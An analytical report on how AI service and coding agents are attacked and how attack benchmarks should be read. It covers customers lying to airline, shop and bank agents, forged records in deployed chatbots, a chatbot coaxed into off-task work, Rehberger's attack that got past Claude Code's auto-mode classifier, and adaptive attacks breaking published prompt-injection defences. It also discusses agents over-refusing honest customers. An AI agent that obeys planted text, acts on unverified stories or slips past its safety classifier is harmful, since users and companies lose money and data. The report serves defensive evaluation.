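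The plain requests serve as a control. The agent broke the rules in 42.5% of attempts when nobody had planned a deception, which suggests that many of its failures under attack were ordinary mistakes in applying the policy. CRAFT raised that rate by 27.5 percentage points.

The researchers also tested CRAFT with parts removed. Removing the copy that plans the invented circumstances lowered the success rate most, from 70.0% to 46.6%, while removing the copy that reads the policy lowered it to 55.0%. Without the adviser on what to avoid, the rate fell only to 67.5%, or two fewer successes in 80, although Nakash and colleagues also consider it important for the customer to leave out incriminating facts.

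The 70% figure is above average for this attack. Nakash and colleagues tried all 25 pairings of five models as attacker and agent, and CRAFT averaged 61.1%, compared with 46.7% for plain requests. When GPT-4o attacked DeepSeek-V3, planning hardly helped (53.8% against 52.5%). There are also only 20 airline cases. If they were a random sample of the forbidden requests an airline might receive, the 95% interval for the share on which CRAFT could succeed within four attempts would run from 62% to 97%. All the models date from 2024, so these rates are for agents that few companies would choose today.

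### Why the shop did better than the airline

In the shop's cases, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 3 of 120 attempts. Its highest success rate was 31.7%, against an open model called Qwen2.5. The rules probably explain part of the difference between the shop and airline results, though the two sets of cases also differ in other ways. The shop's agent had a tool for verifying identity, and a persuasive story doesn't change its result. The airline's agent could take the passenger's word for circumstances it had not checked.

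Airline service was also the easiest to exploit in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025), which tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of service. Each model wrote a single reply and had no tools, so the test measures what an agent promises rather than what it does. Promises can still be expensive, since courts have held companies to what their chatbots say, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports. The graders were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so both judged their own replies.

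### When the customer can't see the rules

CRAFT reads the agent's full policy before it attacks. That is realistic for fare conditions, which airlines publish, but much less so for a company's internal rules on fraud. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested a shop's agent against customers who knew nothing about its policy, instructions or tools. Each customer has a story, a personality and a list of tactics, such as claiming urgency or asking for a manager, and has to learn from the agent's replies what might work.

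The researchers wrote 17 such attacks and paired each with at least one similar request that the rules allow. In one attack, the customer wants a refund put on a new gift card and sent to an outside address without the necessary approval. In the matching request, an honest customer wants a refund put on a gift card already linked to the account.

| Model behind the agent | Failures, attacker with no set tactics | Failures, scripted attack | Failures, scripted attack after an honest request |
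|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

These failure rates are per conversation, and they include more than the cases where a customer talked the agent into breaking the rules. After trying these tactics, the customer usually asks for something the rules allow. An agent that resists every tactic but then refuses or mishandles this request also fails. A company would want to know about both kinds of failure, but they call for opposite remedies.

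Each model faced 153 scripted attacks, made up of 17 stories in nine versions each, with different names, orders and account details. Another 17 stories could easily change the ranking of models with similar failure rates. There is stronger evidence that the scripts increase failures, because the failure rate rose for all six models and the average roughly doubled, from 20.5% to 39.3%.

In the last column of the table, the customer first makes an honest request, which the agent fulfils, and then begins an unrelated attack in the same conversation. The average failure rate rose by another 17 points, which Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute to trust built up during the honest request. Conversation length alone did not have the same effect. For two of the models, the average failure rate was 39.9% when the attack stretched over a similar number of messages without an honest request, compared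 with 57.2% after one. Forgetting the rules doesn't seem to be the cause either, because sending the agent the whole policy again just before the attack made no real difference.

The agent may also have treated a check from the first request as if it covered the second. For example, after confirming the customer's identity, it might skip the separate approval that a new gift card needs. An experiment in which the first request required no checks could help distinguish this explanation from general trust in the customer.

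### Fraud against a bank's agent

A bank's agent can do more harm than a shop's, because it can empty an account rather than just give away a refund. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, August 2026) tests an agent in a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers and an internal library of 698 policy documents. The agent has 17 tools for tasks such as resetting a PIN, unfreezing a card or transferring money. In each of 107 attacks, a simulated caller tries to get it to do something unsafe.

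Four agents completed the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the attacks safely, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. With one run per attack, the margin of error on each figure is about nine points either way, so only the gap between the best and the worst is fairly clear. The kind of fraud mattered more than the choice of agent. The following totals combine all four agents' results for some of the categories.

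| Kind of fraud | Attacks handled safely |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a payment card | 30 of 36 |
| Instructions planted in a record or message | 27 of 36 |
| Taking over someone's account | 24 of 36 |
| False disputes and claims by the account's own holder | 16 of 36 |
| Payments by a customer whom a scammer has deceived | 14 of 36 |
| Money mules | 5 of 36 |

A money mule passes criminals' money through their own account. In the three worst categories, the caller can be who they claim to be, so verifying identity helps little. The agent has to recognise that a real customer is asking for something harmful. When a customer has been deceived, the caller is also the victim, and the attacker never speaks to the agent.

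Each attack comes with a list of requirements, and the result counts as unsafe if the agent misses any of them. The agent may need to recognise the warning sign, keep customers' details private, record what it did and give the right reason when it passes the case to an employee. An unsafe result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that money left the bank, because an agent can block a transfer and still fail by giving the wrong reason. The 107 attacks have 334 requirements, or about three each. An agent that met each requirement 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 61% of attacks.

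The grading could also have missed some unsafe actions. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, played the caller and then judged the conversation. Pai and Xian warn that such a judge can miss an unsafe action when the agent's words sound careful, and these runs did not use the program they designed to check the account records. The test also had no legitimate customers, so it can't measure how often agents refuse requests they should accept. The agents were mostly small or mid-tier models, and a bank could choose a stronger one.

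Most of these scores come from an easy setting, in which a search of the library returned the policy documents relevant to the attack. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the fall to poor searching. This is plausible, since an agent can't apply a rule it hasn't found, but they had identified the required documents for only 21 of the 107 attacks. The fall amounts to about 14 attacks, so poor searching could explain all of it only if the agent's result had changed from safe to unsafe on most of those 21. Some of the difference may be chance, because the agent faced each attack only once in each setting.

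### A valid request that the conversation makes unsafe

Several of the bank attacks depend on something the caller said or did earlier. In one of Pai and Xian's examples, the caller admits that the money in her account is payroll belonging to a third party, then asks for a transfer between two accounts in her own name.

The caller has already said that the money isn't hers, so the agent should decline the transfer and pass the case to an employee, giving her admission as the reason. Moving other people's wages through personal accounts is a common sign of money laundering, and the transfer could make the money harder to trace. An agent that checks only the current request would approve the transfer if her balance covered it, because she has passed the identity check and owns both accounts.

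A different customer could send the same final message and be entitled to the transfer, so safety here depends on both the request and the conversation before it. A filter that reads one message at a time would have to treat both customers alike. A permission check that looks only at each account's owner and balance would have to do the same, because the admission appears only in the conversation.

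Other attacks use the same structure but replace the admission with a failed attempt. After repeated failures, for example, the bank's rules may lock a card until its owner visits a branch. A later request to activate the card by phone would be fine for most customers but not for this one. Across the four agents, 25 of 68 attacks that chained several steps (37%) ended safely. These attacks are also longer than most of the others, so their history may not fully explain the result. Pai and Xian plan to test this by comparing agents that see the full conversation with agents that see only the latest message.

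In TACT-Bench, an honest request made the agents too lenient with an unrelated one, and in FraudBench, agents often weren't strict enough after a customer admitted wrongdoing. Even if a bank fixed both problems within a conversation, a caller could hang up and start again. Unless the agent had recorded the admission on the account, the next conversation would have no record of it.

### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

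In tau-break, TACT-Bench and FraudBench, a language model plays the customer. Two 2026 studies used tasks from tau-bench to compare models with people in that role.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as customers in all 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to supply all the details at the start, stayed polite and tried another approach when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. About 29% of the people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers.

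Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop's tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had picked the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With American participants, the rate was 45.2% overall, 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore about right on average for the first group but overestimated the agent's success rate with the second. In a separate run of all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

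The simulation underestimated how often the agent would succeed at the hardest tasks. The agent had failed these in all five runs with a simulated customer, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this gap is expected, because tasks chosen for five failures out of five will include a few that the agent failed by chance.

Both studies looked at ordinary customers, so they don't show whether a simulated liar is better or worse than a real one. A model that volunteers too much information and gives way too easily would make a poor fraudster, but it never gets tired or nervous, and CRAFT's attacker worked from the whole policy. Developers also train models not to help with fraud, which limits which models can play the part. Pai and Xian avoided Claude Fable 5 as the caller because it often declined to act as a fraudulent customer, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard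 some runs because GPT-5.6 Sol refused its role. A practised human fraudster with money at stake may well try things that none of these simulated callers did.

The findings apply more directly to benign controls. Simulated honest customers state the order number at once and accept the agent's questions calmly, whereas real ones may forget the number, contradict themselves, get angry or ask again after a refusal, all of which can make them look like attackers. Tests with simulated customers will therefore probably underestimate over-refusal. The dialect gap suggests that over-refusal could affect some groups more than others, although neither study measured it by group.

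Asking customers whether the agent did well wouldn't solve the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench had scored as failures. Some of the disagreement arises because tau-bench's scoring is strict and sometimes mistaken, but a passenger who received a refund she wasn't owed would presumably also be satisfied.

### Evidence from working products

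Security researchers have found serious flaws in service agents that companies already use. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes work that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at the security conference DEF CON. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which businesses pay outsiders who report security flaws. His work on service agents earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends.

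Many of the flaws were failures to check who was writing. Some products assumed a message came from an account's owner without properly verifying it, then disclosed or changed the owner's details. Others failed to distinguish the company's own statements from text supplied by an outsider. In one example, a forged record of an earlier approval leads to a $4,200 refund, much as the travel agency's false note might at the airline.

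A more sceptical model would have given limited protection in such cases, because the surrounding software had presented the attacker as the customer or the false text as official. TACT-Bench would not have caught these flaws, since it assumes that the company's tools and records can be trusted. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire add that approval by an employee is a weak safeguard if the attacker can control what the employee sees. The payments are good evidence that companies considered the problems real, but they don't give a success rate, which would require a count of the products that resisted the attacks.

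Some customers try to use a company's chatbot as a free general-purpose AI model. At a security conference in Prague, the Spanish researcher Chema Alonso got the chatbot on a comics website to write computer code for him, as Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"). The chatbot refused when he asked directly but complied when he connected the request to choosing a comic. He then got it to write a biscuit recipe and a science-fiction story. One such conversation does very little damage, but the company pays for the computing, and Alonso warned that criminals could use such chatbots as a source of free AI.

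Documented losses to customers who manipulated an agent are harder to find. Companies have little reason to publicise them, and may not notice a lie that worked. The incidents that reach the press can also be ordinary errors. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle because the dealer thought the price was too generous. Hughes considered the offer reasonable, so the customer had probably done nothing more than ask.

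## Why can an assistant that scored zero be broken weeks later?

A score of zero means that no attack in one test set succeeded against one version of a product, but real attackers can try other attacks. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a setting called auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, and cited a test in which all 720 attacks failed. Nineteen days later, a security researcher published an attack on the same setting that worked in most of his runs.

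### The test behind the zero

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. Users approved 93% of the requests in March 2026 and 97% by August. Auto mode instead sends each tool call to a classifier, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Another check scans the web pages and files the agent reads and warns it about anything that looks like a planted instruction.

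Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

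Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to measure resistance to planted instructions. The company wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have done serious harm outside a test, such as leaking private data or sending money to a fraudster.

| Model and setting | Attack success rate, per attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each model |
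| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the zero score, because the attacks almost never worked on the Claude models even with the permission checks off. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded without the checks. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them for the newer ones.

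The same article also reports tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were unusually malicious, so 7% is not the miss rate in normal use. The figure also covers only the classifier, and an attack must get past the model too. Still, Anthropic knew before the launch that some attacks could get past auto mode, and wrote that it "does not eliminate risk".

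Cat Wu, also at Anthropic, had been less cautious, telling Willison in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped deliberate attacks.

### A working attack

Johann Rehberger, who has studied attacks on AI agents for years, broke auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he asked the agent to summarise a web page, and it ended up running his code on the user's computer. The agent was using Claude Opus 5, one of the three models that had scored zero. Each step it took looked reasonable, so the classifier had no obviously dangerous action to block.

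Rehberger tried three variants, five times each. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main variant succeeded three times and the other two succeeded three and four times. In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked it from doing so. A classifier that flags destructive commands can easily misclassify a clean-up as an attack.

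Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and told him the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". It said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and limiting its access to the network. Rehberger thought this reply was inconsistent with the publicity about the zero score. Crosley considers the reply honest, and argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the score as a property of the product. The reply is consistent with the August article, which acknowledged that some risk remained. But a programmer who remembered only that 720 attacks had failed would have expected stronger protection than a best-effort classifier.

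### How both results can be true

If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper 95% limit on the success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios were independent, the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. The overall percentages don't show which limit is closer to the truth. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% represents 42 successes, which could be one success in each of 42 scenarios or successes on nearly every attempt in as few as five.

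Luck is a very poor explanation for the success of Rehberger's attack, whichever limit we use. If its true success rate were 4%, three or more successes in five runs would happen about once in 1,700 experiments. At 0.4%, the chance would be less than one in a million. Both limits apply only to attacks from the same population as the 72 scenarios, and his almost certainly wasn't.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed an instruction from the website. In what Willison calls a "confused environment attack", the attacker arranged the agent's surroundings so that an ordinary action had a harmful effect. Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions, so 7,200 attempts of the same kind would have lowered both limits without including an attack like this one.

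*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared two kinds of attack on the same test, AgentDojo, which simulates offices, bank accounts and travel bookings. With no defence added to the agent, 935 existing attacks that plant instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attacks that corrupted the data the agent relied on, without changing what it was trying to do, succeeded 49.1% of the time. A developer who ran only the existing attacks would have concluded, from a large sample, that the agent was nearly immune.

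Even a random sample of all possible attacks could miss a rare kind. If one scenario in a thousand resembled Rehberger's, a random set of 72 would include none of them 93% of the time. But an attacker who has found such a scenario can keep using it instead of choosing at random.

### Testing with attackers who adapt

A developer must choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then study it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests should work the same way. Nicholas Carlini later contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode, so the company would have known about the argument.

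The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in the original reports. The researchers' automated attackers learned from earlier attempts, and for each defence the team chose the method it thought most likely to work. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the grader.

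| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 100% |
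| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden task to check whether the input changes a model's behaviour | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

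AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2%. Data Sentinel's figure, unlike the others, is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never worked, the automated search broke 69% of cases, and the participants together broke all of them. This shows that a defence can survive a good automated attacker and still have weaknesses that people can find. It doesn't show that the average participant was better than the program, because hundreds of people with many attempts have an advantage over a single program.

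These percentages can't be compared with the zero for auto mode. Trajectory Labs counted attempts with attacks it had already written, while Nasr and colleagues let the attacker keep revising. They also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, however much effort it took. A company can conclude from the table that a near-zero score on known attacks is weak evidence of safety, but not that nine in ten real attacks would succeed.

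### The review of 78 studies

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) seems to offer much broader support. It reviews 78 studies and concludes that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences.

The review covers 78 studies but takes its success rates mainly from three sources, one of which is the work by Nasr and colleagues. It repeated none of the experiments, so treating it as separate confirmation would count some of the same results twice.

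The review's figures are also inconsistent. A table of six defences under adaptive attack includes success rates of 78% and 82%, both below the 85% in the summary. The table attributes its results to Nasr and colleagues but gives 89% for PIGuard, where they reported 71%, and 78% for Model Armor, where they reported more than 90%. The review is useful as a catalogue of attacks on coding assistants, but it is safer to take success rates from the original experiments.

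### How much depends on the attacker

An adaptive test can mislead too, because a poor attacker makes any defence look good. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AutoDojo* that people often helped create the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work.

Ma and colleagues built a cheaper, automated attacker and used it against ten defences. For each target, a language model writes six rounds of planted text. It receives only the success rate of each version and isn't told which defence it faces. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the PIGuard filter stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The best earlier automated method reached 18.1% with the same agent and budget. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against PIGuard with a stronger attacker, although they also used a different model. A claim that a defence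 withstood adaptive attacks therefore means little unless the report describes the attacker and how many attempts it had.

In a few tests, a fixed list of attacks did better than an adaptive attacker, partly because Ma and colleagues required their attacker to write something new even where the old text already worked well. Three of the ten defences, all of which limit the agent's actions, also held up against adaptive attacks, keeping the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task. Adaptive testing can thus distinguish between defences that a fixed test would score about the same.

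The results also depend on how fully the user specifies the task. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to carry out whatever a document listed. A test made up of precise requests would therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed against an assistant whose users mostly give vague ones.

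In tests by Ma and colleagues, the fixed attacks worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to stop nearly all of them. Auto mode's zero is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### What fixed tests and single attacks can measure

A fixed set of attacks is better than an adaptive attacker for comparing two versions of a product. In the Trajectory Labs test, GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same attacks in both Codex settings, and automatic review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. If each setting had faced a different attacker, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the review.

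The comparison between companies is less certain. Attacks tuned on an older Claude model might work better on newer Claude models than on an OpenAI model, or they might work worse if Anthropic had since trained away the weaknesses they exploited. The test also included only the safeguards in the coding products, not those in each company's browser extension.

Fixed sets also catch regressions, which are failures that an update introduces. If a new version fails in a scenario that earlier versions always passed, the developer knows where to look. With an adaptive attacker, a worse score might only mean that the attacker had improved. Apollo Research used a fixed set well when it tested an Anthropic classifier. It showed Anthropic some successful attacks, waited for the company to improve the classifier, and then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about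 half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, a small loss that a single overall score would not have shown.

Rehberger's five runs per variant show something different from either kind of test. They prove that an attack was possible, but they give a poor estimate of how often it works. With three successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 15% to 95%. He presumably also published the variants that worked best, and he described his results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The experiment doesn't show how many Claude Code users will encounter such an attack.

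It also doesn't refute Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than a typical person approving commands. Each step looked harmless, so a tired programmer might well have approved them all. Researchers would have to show people the same sequence of requests to find out. But one repeatable attack may matter more than a better average safety record to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with valuable passwords.

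A developer can use both methods by running the fixed set on every release, having people and programs look for new attacks, and adding the successful ones to the set. But adding an attack to the set also makes that attack easier to train against.

### When test items leak into training

Once a test is public, its text may end up in the training data for later models. Developers may also train on the known attacks deliberately to make a model safer. Either way, the model can learn to recognise the wording of the test without becoming much better at resisting attacks in general. Nasr and colleagues warn that the existing sets are small, which makes this overfitting more likely.

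The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, which fits that explanation, but the adaptive attack was also stronger. Testers could separate the two causes by rewording the old attacks without making them stronger. If the success rate jumped, the defence had probably learned the old wording.

Leakage of this kind is an unlikely explanation for the zero in August, because Trajectory Labs had kept its scenarios from Anthropic. But even a private set wears out if a developer keeps using its scores to make decisions. Suppose the airline tries 20 versions of its service agent on 72 private scenarios and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate. All 20 are equally weak, and each has a 5% chance of breaking in any scenario. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version scores zero is

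1 − (1 − 0.95^72)^20,

or about 40%. Nobody has seen the scenarios, and yet the airline may well release an agent with a perfect score that is no safer than the other 19. It could avoid this by testing the chosen version once more, on scenarios that played no part in the choice.

### When the product changes

Claude Code's zero was also out of date by the time Anthropic published it. Trajectory Labs had tested version 2.1.205, which was current on 17 July. According to the newsletter The Daily Claude, by early August version 2.1.223 had fixed several flaws in the permission system, including one that could hide parts of a command from its checks. If those flaws already existed in July, none of the 720 attempts had exposed them. The Codex result was out of date too, since OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review about a week before Anthropic's article appeared.

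Rehberger's result also describes an older version. On 1 September, Anthropic released a version in which auto mode no longer approves certain actions by itself, such as fetching cloud credentials, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. It also asks before the agent first reads a file outside the project's folders. Crosley notes that Anthropic doesn't claim either change would have stopped the attack. Someone would have to run it again to find out, so neither zero nor 60% to 80% is an established figure for the current product.

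People may also apply a feature's score to products where nobody measured it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, and added a note that the figures in the August article apply only to Claude Code. An app with different tools lets an attacker plant text in different places and cause different kinds of harm, so it needs its own test scenarios.

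## How do the newest models score, and who tests them?

In the main public tests from autumn 2026, the best models resist about 97% or more of individual attacks. But a model's score depends heavily on who runs the test. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 3.77% of the instructions that OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, planted, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, measured an attack success rate of 19.03% for the same model in Codex with full access. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reported 33.3% in its *FrontierBreach* test.

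The gap between the three results could have arisen without bias, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and the three tests used different tasks, tools and attacks. But the results also fall in the order you would expect from the testers' interests. A developer wants its own model to look strong, a rival benefits if it looks weaker, and a security company can sell more if it looks very weak.

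### Developers testing their own models

Developers have the best access of any tester. They can switch off the filters, look inside the model and attack it as often as they can afford to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search the model automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Very few outsiders could match that. But developers also choose which tests to run and publish, and potential customers read the results.

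OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for two models that became available in ChatGPT on 7 October. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks") that GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying users, scored 99.99% against direct prompt injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. GPT-6 Luna, the free version, scored 99.79% and 95.80%.

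GPT-Red supplied the attacks, and OpenAI had defined both tests in the GPT-5.6 card. In the direct test, GPT-Red writes as the user. In the indirect test, its text reaches an agent through a tool. Each final attack is a single message, and the score is the percentage of attempts that fail. A score of 99.99% means one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, and 97.13% means nearly three in 100 did. If each attempt had the same independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

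Both tests concern orders that conflict with higher-ranking instructions, so a model could score 99.99% and still believe the airline passenger's lie.

GPT-6 Sol appears slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, down from 0.05% and 3.77%. Luna became easier to attack indirectly, going from 2.94% to 4.20%. Neither comparison is reliable, because the figures come from separate cards and OpenAI may have used a stronger GPT-Red in October. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that scores from separate cards are generally not comparable, because the graders and data change. That warning is about a different group of tests, but the same problem probably applies here.

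### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, pays members of the public to break AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public contests use models with their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, and the vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements.

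Gray Swan's clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it ranks its own customers' products. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI also sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a contest this autumn. Gray Swan may be reluctant to embarrass these companies, but it also benefits if people believe that models need more testing. The models are anonymous during a contest, which helps protect against favouritism because participants can't easily target a particular company.

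Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 24 models in a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

At 0.3% per attempt, an attacker has about a 26% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.997^100). An even chance would take about 231 attempts, compared with only six against Nemotron. This is a large practical difference, but an attacker who can automate the attempts could still make 231 of them.

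Gray Swan seems to count each message from a participant as an attempt. A jailbreak that takes ten messages would then count as nine failures and one success, so the success rate per conversation could be much higher than the rate per attempt. The 100 attempts in the calculation might also be only ten conversations of ten messages each.

The tracker shows larger totals below the contest's results, with 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. They are unlabeled and cover 26 models, while the contest ranked 24. They may be for the November contest with two unranked models included, or for a different contest. They aren't totals for all of Gray Swan's contests, which have covered 147 models since September 2024. If 4,508 people did send 5.7 million messages in twelve days, each would have averaged about 105 a day, which is a lot to type by hand, so it is safer not to attribute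 the totals to the November contest.

Whichever contest the totals describe, they show that success depended heavily on the attacker. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. An average over everyone's attempts would greatly underestimate the threat from a skilled participant with a working method.

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its contests into private tests, which it runs on new models as they come out. In one test of requests for help with chemical weapons, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Developers guard these subjects especially closely, so an airline can't assume its AI agent would resist attacks involving refunds equally well.

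### A security company's test of office work

PromptArmor bases its attacks on ones its researchers have found in real products. It inserts them into tasks from GDPval, an existing collection of professional work such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. A program checks whether each attack worked.

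The company sells security and advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates of any test on leading models, so it has a reason to choose scenarios in which models fail. The successes are still real, but the rates are a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary office work.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 2.2 |
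| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 4.0 |

These are nine of the 22 models on the leaderboard. The differences between neighbouring models are often too small to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, may not really be safer than Gemini 4 Argon.

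The margins may also be too narrow. Every score on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, and a note reads "k=5". If this means PromptArmor ran 42 test cases five times each, runs of the same case would tend to succeed or fail together. At worst, if all five runs always agree, the margins should be more than twice as wide.

A low score on this test also doesn't mean that a model can withstand a persistent attacker. Kurakin and colleagues allowed many attacks per scenario, switched off Google's external filters, and successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of their scenarios.

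The overall score combines many industries, so a hospital would need results for its own kind of work. An agent that resists attacks hidden in financial reports may be more vulnerable to those hidden in a referral letter.

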